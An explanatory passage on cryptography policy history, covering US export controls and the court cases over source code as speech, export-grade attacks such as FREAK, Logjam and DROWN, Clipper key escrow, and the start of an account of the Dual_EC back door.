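The US Munitions List included cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) that the list also included tanks and body armour. Exporters unsure about a product could ask the State Department for a ruling. Goods with both civil and military uses came under the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which were usually easier to satisfy. The two sets of rules overlapped for cryptography, and the NSA had a strong advisory role in both departments' licensing decisions, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The NSA therefore helped decide how well American companies could protect their foreign customers, even though it wanted to read foreign messages.

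Export rules depended on what a product's encryption was for. Landau and colleagues explained that companies generally could not export strong encryption that hid the content of messages. The Commerce Department usually granted licences for products that only proved who had sent a message or that nobody had altered it, because an intelligence agency could still read the text.

These rules affected few companies at first. By Pierce's figures, American exports of cryptographic devices more than doubled between 1978 and 1979 but still came to only $1.8 million. By the 1990s the same rules applied to web browsers and office software, which sold millions of copies, so licensing each buyer separately was impractical. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on a faster export procedure for these mass-market programs. The State Department would transfer them to the Commerce Department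 if they used approved ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. For public-key encryption, which needs longer keys for the same strength, the usual limit was 512 bits.

The table shows how long a machine would need to try every key at 100 billion keys a second, slightly faster than the machine the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998.

| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
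| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 11 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 8.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ years |

A 40-bit key could be broken even without special hardware. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found the key to a connection made with the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Netscape also had a 128-bit version for Americans, but many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product and sold the weak one to everybody. The export rules thus reduced security inside the United States, where no law limited the strength of encryption.

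### The investigation of Philip Zimmermann

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with public-key methods. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached foreign countries. In 1993 the US Customs Service began to investigate whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Federal prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining their decision.

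As with the Meyer letter, no court decided whether the government's reading of the rules was right, but Zimmermann had spent three years under criminal investigation. Other programmers were still unsure whether putting a program on an American computer that foreigners could reach counted as exporting it.

Zimmermann's supporters got around the export rules, which did not cover printed books. In 1995 MIT Press published a book of PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it, so nobody had to export the software in electronic form.

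### A book and a diskette

Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, had already asked the State Department to rule on the difference between print and software. In February 1994 he submitted Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contained source code for several strong ciphers. The department replied within three weeks that it did not control the book's export. Karn then submitted a diskette with the same code. The department ruled that the diskette was a "defense article" and rejected two appeals, the second in June 1995.

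Karn sued. In its *Reply Memorandum in Further Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, the State Department based its argument on what the diskette could do. Karn had conceded that the code on the diskette would become part of a working encryption program after a few more steps. A reader of the book would first have to type or scan the code.

Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing which items belonged on the Munitions List, so he considered only the constitutional claims. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the code. He reasoned that the government was restricting the diskette because it could help foreign targets hide their communications, not because of the ideas in it. The restriction therefore had to pass only a moderate test, which the Supreme Court had used in a case about burning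 draft cards. Under that test, the restriction had to serve an important government interest and limit speech no more than necessary.

Karn argued that the restriction achieved nothing, since foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey replied that this was a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he would not examine. On this reasoning, an exporter could never win by showing that a control had stopped working. Richey also noted that Karn agreed that using the code from the book took more time and effort. But only the first person had to type it in, since everyone else could copy that person's file.

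### The 1996 report and the move to Commerce

In November 1993, Congress asked for an independent study of cryptography policy. The National Academies formed a 16-member committee that included former officials and sceptics of the government. Thirteen obtained full security clearances and heard classified briefings. These thirteen agreed that the secret details mattered for particular decisions but were "not particularly relevant to the larger issues" of policy. The study group that recommended voluntary review in 1981 had lacked such access. The 1996 committee could not prove that the agencies had told it everything, but it pointed out that the agencies had every reason to present their strongest case.

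The committee's report, published in May 1996, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that no law limit the encryption Americans could make, sell or use within the United States. The committee wanted the government to relax export controls gradually but keep some of them. It recommended that companies be able to export products with 56-bit DES easily, starting immediately. It would also have let approved foreign companies buy stronger products if they agreed to provide decrypted information in response to a lawful request.

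President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996. The new rules allowed exports of 56-bit products for two years, but only if the manufacturer promised to develop a way for the government to recover keys. The committee had not asked for this condition, a form of the key escrow that the White House had promoted with the Clipper chip in 1993.

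The move changed little for people who published source code. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruling, describes how the EAR treated encryption more strictly than other software by denying it the exemptions for publicly available software, basic research and products already sold abroad. Posting encryption code on a website counted as an export unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out. Printed code remained exempt, but the government reserved the right to control it if it was easy to scan.

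The change of department also delayed the lawsuits. In January 1997 the appeals court in Washington sent Karn's case back to the lower court because of the new rules (*Karn v. U.S. Department of State*, 1997). Karn applied again, and Commerce turned him down as well.

### Whether source code is speech

Daniel Bernstein had a stronger claim because he wanted to publish his own research. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had designed an encryption method called Snuffle. The arms rules covered encryption but exempted one-way hash functions, which reduce a text to a short code that is infeasible to reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd. Snuffle turned any suitable hash function into a cipher, and its source code filled fewer than four printed pages.

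Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle. The department said he needed one for the source code, and also for an academic paper and a set of English instructions that described the method. After he sued in 1995, the department decided that it did not control the paper. A district court ruled for him three times in 1996 and 1997.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the last of these rulings, two to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government did not seriously dispute this, but argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling the user anything, and that the rules were aimed only at this function. Fletcher answered that source code cannot run until another program translates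 it, and that people also write it for each other to read. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel the code's protection as speech. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech.

The panel found that the export rules were a prior restraint and lacked the safeguards such a system needs. Officials could refuse a licence under a vague standard of national security and foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to decide, but could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal to a court. Bernstein submitted statements from other people affected by the rules, including Zimmermann and a law professor who said he had censored his own work.

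In his dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that encryption code is primarily a tool, because most people who download it cannot read it and just want to keep their messages secret. The rules also covered encryption hardware and exempted printed articles, which suggested to him that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. Nelson accepted that Bernstein used code to communicate and might have a valid claim about his own work, but thought this did not justify striking down rules that mostly governed other uses.

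Both judges were partly right, since the same code could explain a cipher to a reader and encrypt mail. The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) offered a way to account for both uses. Peter Junger, the law professor who had given a statement for Bernstein, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook but would need a licence for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. The district court ruled against him because it thought the code's function outweighed its expressive content.

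The appeals court reversed this decision in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Code is still protected when it also performs a function, but a court should consider that function when judging the government's reasons for a restriction. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". Under this test, Karn could have made the argument that Richey had refused to hear. The court returned the case to the lower court without applying the test, because the government had changed the rules again in January.

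### What remained of the rulings

On 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing the Bernstein opinion, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and ordered a rehearing by a larger group of judges. The rehearing never took place, because the January 2000 rules came out first and the court sent the case back to the district court in April. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. According to Brausch (2016), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the district judge decided in 2003 that he lacked standing, meaning that he could not show an injury that a court can address. McCullagh (2003) reported that she dismissed the case only after the government promised not to enforce parts of the rules.

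Karn also dropped his case after the January rules. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), he wrote that he had got everything he wanted "for all practical purposes". He was also encouraged that two appeals courts had held that source code is protected speech. By then, however, the Ninth Circuit had withdrawn its opinion, and only the Junger ruling still had force as precedent. It binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

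Appeals courts still disagree about when code counts as speech. In February 2026 the Third Circuit decided *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a case about files for 3D-printing guns. It introduced a five-factor test for deciding when code is speech, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Defense Distributed lost because it had not given enough facts to show that its code was expressive, as Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) explained. Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the court refused a rehearing in April. The plaintiffs have asked the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement.

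The encryption cases protect programmers less than people often suppose. Even the Bernstein panel said that much software is not expressive, and no final appeals court judgment held that the encryption export rules were unconstitutional.

### The rules of 2000 and those in force today

The government had begun to relax its export controls before the last rulings. In 1998 it stopped requiring exporters of 56-bit products to promise key recovery. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would remove most of the remaining limits, and the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could post publicly available source code after telling the government where to find it. Exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea were still prohibited.

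American law still controls the export of encryption. The Export Administration Regulations cover products that use shared keys longer than 56 bits or RSA keys longer than 512 bits, which includes nearly everything now in use. Most exports qualify for an exception that removes the need for an individual licence, though some companies must submit a product for review or file an annual report. Stricter rules apply to products such as large network systems and codebreaking tools, particularly when the customer is a foreign government. Since 2021, people who publish source code based on standard encryption methods have not had to notify anyone. Military encryption remains on the Munitions List.

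### Why the government gave way

The lawsuits probably explain the new treatment of source code. The White House announced the policy change four months after the Bernstein ruling, while the ruling still stood. By exempting public source code, the government also avoided a rehearing it might have lost. But the courts had not ordered it to let companies sell browsers with strong encryption abroad. Those companies exported finished programs to customers who would never read the code, so they had a much weaker free-speech claim than Bernstein did.

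Industry had more influence on the commercial rules. Software companies complained that foreign customers would not buy products with 40-bit keys, and in 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. Congress could have passed a law that left the administration with less control than the administration's own rules did.

Foreign competition supported the companies' argument. Hoffman and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of the products used strong encryption, so a determined foreign buyer could get it without an American licence. The figures don't cover how many customers the products had or how well they worked, so we can't tell from them how much business American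 firms lost. The United States had tried to limit the foreign supply by persuading other countries to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 exporting states, agreed to control mass-market products with keys above 64 bits, but some large software-producing countries, such as India and Israel, were not members.

The internet made all these pressures harder to resist. PGP spread abroad online within days, and online shopping gave millions of people a reason to want encryption. The internet also let foreign programmers supply what American companies could not export. Eric Young wrote a free library of web encryption code in Australia, and it became the basis of OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's web servers later used.

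On this evidence, pressure from industry and Congress was the most direct reason for freeing commercial products from export controls. The internet and foreign suppliers made that pressure effective by weakening the case for control. The NSA may also have found other ways to read encrypted traffic, which would have made it more willing to compromise, but the public record of the 1999 decision does not show whether it had.

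The controls brought the agency some benefit by slowing the spread of encryption in ordinary products for several years, during which most email and web traffic remained easy to read. Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much useful information this provided, but the later damage to security is easier to measure.

### Export-grade keys after 2000

When a browser connects to a secure website, the browser and server first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s the designers of the protocols for this, SSL and its successor TLS, included export-grade options so that an American server could communicate with a browser sold abroad. No one needed these options after the export rules changed, but many programs kept them for compatibility with old software. Three groups of researchers found ways to use them against people with modern browsers.

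Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) described the first attack, FREAK, in *A Messy State of the Union*. It works as follows:

1. The browser asks the server for ordinary RSA encryption. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a Wi-Fi router, changes the request to ask for the export version.
2. The server sends a 512-bit RSA key, signed with its normal key.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the short key although it never asked for one.
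4. The attacker factors the 512-bit key, which reveals the secret that protects the connection. He can then read and change everything that passes between the two sides.

Factoring such a key took about seven and a half hours and cost about $100 in rented computer time. Many servers created one export key when they started and reused it until they restarted, so an attacker could factor it once and then break connections immediately. The NSA's public website was one of the vulnerable servers. The programming error affected Apple's Safari and the standard Android browser, among others.

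Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, described Logjam, a similar attack on the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The attacker again changes the browser's request, this time to make the server use a 512-bit prime. The fault was in the TLS protocol, because the server's signed reply did not indicate whether it was export-grade. Most of the codebreaking work depends only on the prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

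The third attack, described in *DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016), could break connections even when neither side used export-grade encryption. It exploited servers that still supported SSLv2, a protocol from 1995, with the same RSA key that they used for modern connections. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections. He then sends altered copies of their encrypted secrets to the server and asks for a 40-bit export cipher. The server decrypts each one and uses part of the result as the key for its reply. The attacker tries all 2⁴⁰ keys to find the one the server used, which gives him a clue about the original secret. With enough clues, he can decrypt one of the recorded connections. A neglected mail server that supported SSLv2 could therefore expose a website that used the same key.

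| Attack | Export-grade remnant | Cost of the attack | Share of web servers vulnerable at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 512-bit RSA keys | 7.5 hours, about $100 | 26.3% of all HTTPS servers, 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust |
| Logjam (2015) | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman primes | One week in advance, then about a minute per connection | 8.4% of the million most popular domains, 3.4% of trusted sites |
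| DROWN (2016) | 40-bit ciphers in SSLv2 | Under 8 hours, $440 | 33% of all HTTPS servers, 22% of those with trusted certificates |

A vulnerable server did not put every visitor at risk, because FREAK also needed a faulty browser, and both FREAK and Logjam required the attacker to interfere with a live connection. None of the papers reports a victim outside a test, although a secret attack of this kind would leave few traces.

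The export rules were not the only cause. Software makers and server operators had 15 years to remove the weak options and often did not, and FREAK relied on an ordinary bug. But there would have been no export-grade keys to exploit if the government had not required them. Officials had treated the weakness as one that would affect only foreigners and could be withdrawn later, but Americans used the same servers, and changing the law could not remove code already installed around the world.

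### Weakened ciphers in European standards

Export limits also weakened ciphers designed in Europe, in ways that were harder to see. GEA-1 protected internet data on second-generation mobile phones. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had it designed in the late 1990s and kept the design secret. It used 64-bit keys, so an attacker should have needed up to 2⁶⁴ guesses to find the key.

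Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2021) obtained the design and showed in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* that an attacker could break GEA-1 in 2⁴⁰ steps. GEA-1 fills three registers of 31, 32 and 33 bits from the key, then uses their contents to encrypt data. The first and third registers together hold 64 bits, but because of the way the cipher fills them, they can start in only 2⁴⁰ of the 2⁶⁴ possible states. An attacker can store a table for the second register and search through the 2⁴⁰ states of the other two.

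The researchers generated a million similar designs at random, and none was nearly as weak as GEA-1. They concluded that the designers had deliberately limited the cipher to 40 bits. ETSI acknowledged to reporters that export rules had restricted the cipher's strength. Phone standards prohibited GEA-1 from 2013, but the researchers found that phones released as late as 2018 still supported it.

TETRA, a radio standard that ETSI published in the 1990s, had a more serious weakness. Police forces, railways and power companies in many countries use the standard. One of its ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the secret design from a commercial radio and reported in *All Cops Are Broadcasting* that the cipher first compresses the key to 32 bits, leaving about 4.3 billion possible keys, which they could search in about a minute on an ordinary laptop.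 They called this a back door. ETSI rejected the term and said that export regulations had determined the strength of the encryption.

ETSI's explanation is plausible, since TEA1 was the version meant for wide export and European emergency services had a different cipher, but it does not address the complaint about secrecy. A company that bought an export-grade browser in 1996 could find out that it used 40-bit keys and decide what to send over it. A power grid operator using TEA1 saw an 80-bit key and had no practical way to learn that the cipher reduced it to 32 bits.

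## Key escrow and government-designed standards in the 1990s

Export controls did not stop Americans from using strong encryption within the United States. There, the government instead published standards and bought products that followed them. In the 1990s it promoted two standards that the NSA had designed, one for digital signatures and the other for encrypted telephones whose keys the government could obtain.

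### The Computer Security Act and the 1989 memorandum

In September 1984 President Reagan issued a directive that put defence officials in charge of protecting sensitive but unclassified information in computers. Clinton Brooks, an NSA official, later wrote in a memo that his agency had "engineered" the directive, which took the task away from the National Bureau of Standards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, obtained the memo and quotes it in its account, *Computer Security Act of 1987*. Civil liberties groups and data companies objected to military control of civilian information, and Congress objected that the President had made policy without it.

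Congress responded with the *Computer Security Act of 1987*, which became law in January 1988. It made NBS, soon renamed NIST, responsible for standards to protect sensitive information in civilian federal computers. NBS had to draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judged them suitable. The President could reject or change a standard, but had to do so personally and notify two congressional committees. Landau and colleagues quote a House report that called the NSA "the wrong agency" to run the programme. However, Congress could not give NIST the NSA's expertise, and NIST still depended on the NSA years later when it standardised Dual_EC.

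In March 1989 the heads of NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum on carrying out the Act. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (Schneier, 1996) reprints the text. The memorandum set up a Technical Working Group, with three members from each agency, which had to review new security techniques before NIST disclosed them. If the agencies could not settle a disagreement within 60 days, either could refer it to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go to the President. NIST could take no action in the meantime. NIST also agreed to request the NSA's help on all matters related to cryptographic algorithms.

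The Act let NIST publish a standard against the NSA's advice, but the memorandum let the NSA delay one by continuing to disagree. Milton Socolar of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, raised this problem with a House subcommittee that May. In *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989), he warned that the President might block a standard before it was issued, without notice to Congress. NIST replied that the review covered only plans for new research, but Socolar thought the NSA could still cause significant delays. He acknowledged that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce and that NIST might exercise strong control in practice. Raymond Kammer, who had signed for NIST, told the Los Angeles Times (*The Nation*, 1989) that the memorandum simply provided "a structure for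 discussions".

### The Digital Signature Standard

The working group's first major test was a standard for digital signatures. The government had last formally invited outsiders to propose public-key algorithms in 1982, according to *Evolution of the Digital Signature Standard*, an appendix to a 1994 OTA report. By 1991 companies including Apple, IBM and Microsoft had bought RSA's signature technology. NIST wanted an algorithm that was free to use and could not encrypt messages. RSA met neither requirement, since it was patented in the United States and worked equally well for encryption. The second requirement kept a federal standard from spreading encryption that the NSA might be unable to read, but it did not make signatures better.

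NIST proposed the Digital Signature Standard (DSS) in August 1991 without mentioning that the NSA had designed its algorithm. It admitted this only after Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an advocacy group, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Banisar (1993), in *New NIST/NSA Revelations*, circulated CPSR's account of what the lawsuit produced:

- In January 1990 the working group reported that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to reconcile the needs of the NSA, NIST and the public.
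- In March the NSA presented a classified proposal for the algorithm. It gave its reasons in a top-secret paper that only senior NIST officials with the right clearance could read, at the NSA's offices.
- In July NIST's members told their director that they had held 18 meetings in 13 months and that further talks would achieve little.
- In October a NIST memo about patents said the agency would deal with them "if we ever get our NSA problem settled".

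CPSR concluded that the NSA had dominated the process. CPSR was suing the government and chose which passages to quote, and the NSA had censored much of the material. But the complaints came from NIST's own staff, who had no reason to exaggerate them in internal papers. In answers to questions about its role, published in the online digest PRIVACY Forum, the NSA cited the Act's requirement that NIST coordinate with it. That requirement explains why the two agencies consulted each other, but not why NIST had concealed who designed the algorithm.

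Critics also attacked the proposed key length of 512 bits, which earlier research had suggested would be only marginally secure. NIST responded by allowing keys of up to 1,024 bits. *Who Holds the Keys?* welcomed the government's recognition that public-key cryptography was useful, but argued that the scheme should be called "the NIST/NSA proposal". The NSA denied knowing of any weakness in the scheme.

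Patents caused further delay. The German mathematician Claus Schnorr had patented a similar algorithm, and the company that acquired his rights offered the government free use in exchange for exclusive rights to the NSA's version. The government declined after public protests, because users outside the government would have had to pay. It adopted the standard in May 1994, as NIST's *Announcing the Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (1994) records.

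Federal adoption did not displace RSA. Route Fifty's *NIST eyes signature revision* (1998) reported that an official on the government's public-key committee called RSA "the de facto commercial standard" and urged NIST to add it. NIST was already planning to adopt industry's standards for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures once they were ready.

### A call with the Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. It cost over $1,000, but officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recounted in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to use it by promising to buy many of the new devices. AT&T recalled the DES model. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the replacement, a chip called Clipper.

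Clipper used Skipjack, a classified cipher that the NSA had developed in the 1980s. Its 80-bit keys gave it nearly 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. A call worked as follows:

1. The two phones agree on a new 80-bit key for the call, called the session key. AT&T's phones did this with the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.
2. Each phone's chip encrypts the session key with its own permanent key, the unit key. The government holds a copy of the unit key in two parts.
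3. The chip adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short code for detecting alterations. It encrypts all 128 bits with a "family key" shared by every Clipper chip. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
4. The phones exchange these fields. A chip will not decrypt the call until it has received a field that passes its check.
5. The chips use Skipjack and the session key to encrypt the conversation.

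Police with a court order would record the encrypted call and send the tape to the FBI. The FBI would decrypt the access field with the family key and read the serial number. It would then ask two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department, for their parts of the unit key. Combining the parts with XOR gives the unit key, which neither part reveals by itself. For example, if four bits of one part are 0110 and the matching bits of the other are 1101, those bits of the unit key are 1011. With the unit key, the FBI could recover the session key and listen to the call.

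The unit key could also decrypt every other call encrypted with that chip. Justice Department rules therefore barred investigators from keeping it after their court order expired, but a breach of the rules would not give a defendant grounds to have the evidence excluded. NIST first estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

Because Skipjack was secret, NIST invited five outside experts to examine it. They included Walter Tuchman, who had led IBM's work on DES. In July 1993 they reported that the cipher appeared strong, but they had not had time for a full investigation and had relied partly on the NSA's account of its own tests.

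### Blaze's attack on the access field

Blaze worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him samples of Tessera, a card that used a chip similar to Clipper to encrypt email and other computer data, and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to know how the chip stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a valid access field.

The Escrowed Encryption Standard blocked the obvious ways to evade escrow. The receiving chip rejected the law enforcement access field if a sender changed a single bit or reused a field from an earlier session key. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could only test the field's checksum and could not verify that the field contained the session key. Blaze (1994) explained in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* that this made it possible to defeat the escrow and still communicate with an unmodified device.

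A random 128-bit field has one chance in 65,536 of passing a 16-bit checksum. A user could have his own chip test random fields until it accepted one, then send that field with his message. The recipient's chip would accept it too, but the FBI would get a meaningless serial number and session key. At 20 tests a second, the search would take about 55 minutes on average. That delay might be acceptable for an email but not at the start of a phone call. Landau and colleagues thought the method probably would not work on the secure telephones of the time.

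The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. NIST (1994) replied in June that the system had met its "basic design objective" and was still the only technology of its kind. This was a reasonable defence of the phones. But the government was also extending escrow to computer data, where the attack was practical. In April the NSA had awarded a contract for between 22,000 and 75,000 Tessera cards.

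### The dispute over escrow

Law enforcement officials argued that strong encryption without escrow would deprive them of one of their best methods of investigation. The wiretap law of 1968 required a judge to find probable cause and to decide that other methods had failed, were unlikely to work or were too dangerous. According to OTA's *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, James Kallstrom of the FBI told Congress that court-approved surveillance had produced more than 22,000 convictions in the ten years to 1992. Police particularly valued wiretaps against organised crime and corruption, where witnesses were scarce. They said wiretap evidence was critical in a Pentagon procurement case that led to 64 convictions and $271 million in fines and recoveries. Officials did not want to give businesses weak encryption, which would have exposed banks and hospitals to criminals.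 Supporters of Clipper also pointed out that most telephone calls had no encryption, so the new phones would make them more private, and that the escrow system's records would make illegal government wiretaps easier to detect.

Critics doubted that criminals would buy a phone the government had announced it could decrypt. A voluntary scheme could preserve wiretapping only if competing products disappeared, so critics feared that the government would eventually ban other encryption. They also thought that spies and criminals would try to steal the escrowed keys. The FBI's past surveillance of Martin Luther King gave them reason to distrust officials' promises of restraint. CPSR objected that the NSA was again designing a civilian system despite the Computer Security Act. Civil liberties groups also argued that a search warrant had never guaranteed that police would understand what they found.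 The benefits of wiretapping were hard to measure, since nobody could tell which convictions would have failed without it. According to court figures, the number of conversations intercepted each year more than quadrupled between 1968 and 1993, to about 1.7 million, while the number of incriminating ones did not rise.

Officials had a good case for wiretapping but a weaker one for Clipper, because the people they most wanted to monitor could choose another product. Later figures suggest that officials also overestimated the immediate danger. Blaze reported that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretap cases in 2010, and that it never prevented them from obtaining evidence. They could often get the unencrypted text or the keys from a computer. These figures omit wiretaps that police never requested because they expected encryption, and they predate the widespread use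 of encrypted messaging apps.

### Government purchasing and its limits

NIST received comments on the proposed Clipper standard from 22 government organisations, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals. Almost all the comments were negative. NIST (1994) described its advisory board's five days of public meetings as useful to the government's review, but the Commerce Department still approved the standard in February 1994. Its use was voluntary for both federal agencies and private buyers.

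The government hoped its own orders would create a market for Clipper. According to OTA, the Justice Department bought 9,000 of AT&T's Clipper phones, which would have cost about $10 million at the retail price. The State Department also offered easier export licences for products with escrow. Companies worried that if a large agency such as the tax service adopted Clipper, everyone who dealt with it electronically might have to follow. There was reason to doubt that government purchasing would have this effect, since the government had already failed to establish a set of network protocols through its purchasing rules.

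The purchases persuaded AT&T to withdraw its DES phone, but they did not create demand for the replacement among other customers. AT&T sold another model with its own cipher and no escrow for about the same price. For computer makers, a Clipper chip cost about $15 in batches of 10,000, and industry experts estimated that it would add $60 to the price of a finished product. By then software could often encrypt data at almost no extra cost. Manufacturers also disliked relying on a chip whose production the NSA controlled, and expected foreign customers to reject a product whose keys the US government held.

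AT&T remained the only company to make a full product based on the scheme. Blaze thought Clipper would have failed even without the flaw he found, because of its cost and the difficulty of protecting the key database. Industry's objections to the hardware and the escrow, made a year before his paper, support his view. Federal purchasing could change the plans of a supplier that wanted a large government order, but it gave private buyers no reason to accept a more expensive product they trusted less.

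The NSA declassified Skipjack in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Outside cryptographers could then examine the cipher instead of relying on the five reviewers. Blaze still called it strong in 2011, which suggests that the NSA had not hidden an obvious weakness in it. Earlier publication could not have answered the objection to escrow, because the access field gave the government the session key regardless of the cipher's strength. It would also have let people build Skipjack devices without the field, which was one reason the NSA had kept the design secret.

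## How the Dual_EC back door works

Buyers of a Clipper phone knew that the government could obtain its keys. Dual_EC, a random-number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, could give similar access to anyone who knew one secret number, and users could not tell whether anyone knew it. That number depends on two constants that the NSA supplied for the standard.

### What a random-number generator has to do

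Encryption programs constantly need random numbers. Some are secret, such as keys. Others, called nonces, are public, and a program only has to avoid using the same one twice. A computer can gather only a limited amount of true randomness from unpredictable events in its hardware, so it uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch this into a long stream of numbers. The generator is a fixed calculation, so anyone who knows its starting point can reproduce the whole stream.

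*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes the usual design of a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number, its internal state. For each output, it computes a new state from the old one and then computes the output from the new state. An attacker who learns the state can calculate every later output, so working back from an output to the state must be infeasible.

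The standard definition of security is stricter. An adversary receives a string of bits that is equally likely to have come from the generator or from a truly random source, and has to say which. The generator's output is indistinguishable from random if nobody can do noticeably better than guessing with a feasible amount of computation. Such a generator is also unpredictable, because anyone who could predict its next bit could use that ability to tell its output from random bits. A generator that fails the test may only be slightly biased, which is less serious than being predictable.

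### Points on a curve

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2. As in the Diffie–Hellman key exchange, cryptographers keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime. With the prime 17, the point Q = (5, 1) lies on this curve because 5³ + 2 × 5 + 2 = 137, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, and 1² is also 1.

To add two points, one draws a line through them, finds the third point where it meets the curve and reverses the sign of y. To double a point, one uses the tangent instead. Adding Q to itself repeatedly gives its multiples 2Q, 3Q and so on:

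| Q | 2Q | 3Q | 4Q | 5Q | 6Q | 7Q | 8Q | 9Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |

The next nine multiples have the same x-coordinates in reverse order, from 10Q = (7, 11) to 18Q = (5, 16). 19Q is a special point that acts as zero, and then the sequence starts again.

Large multiples of Q are easy to compute. Four doublings give 16Q, and a few hundred steps are enough when the multiplier is a 256-bit number. On the small curve above, anyone can find s from Q and sQ by looking it up in the table, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it on a curve of the size used in practice.

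### The algorithm and its secret

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a standard curve. The most common choice was P-256, which has about 2²⁵⁶ points. If x(…) means the x-coordinate of a point, each step works as follows:

1. The generator updates its state: sᵢ = x(sᵢ₋₁P).
2. It computes rᵢ = x(sᵢQ).
3. It drops the first 16 of the 256 bits of rᵢ and outputs the other 240, which make 30 bytes.

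Neither multiplication is feasible to reverse by itself. But P is always some multiple of Q, so there is a number d for which P = dQ. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, brought to public attention what someone who knows d can do. Leaving aside the missing 16 bits, the attack has three steps:

1. The attacker puts the output rᵢ into the curve's equation and solves for y. This gives him the point R = sᵢQ, though not sᵢ itself.
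2. He multiplies R by d. Since dR = dsᵢQ = sᵢ(dQ), the result is sᵢP.
3. The x-coordinate of sᵢP is the generator's next state.

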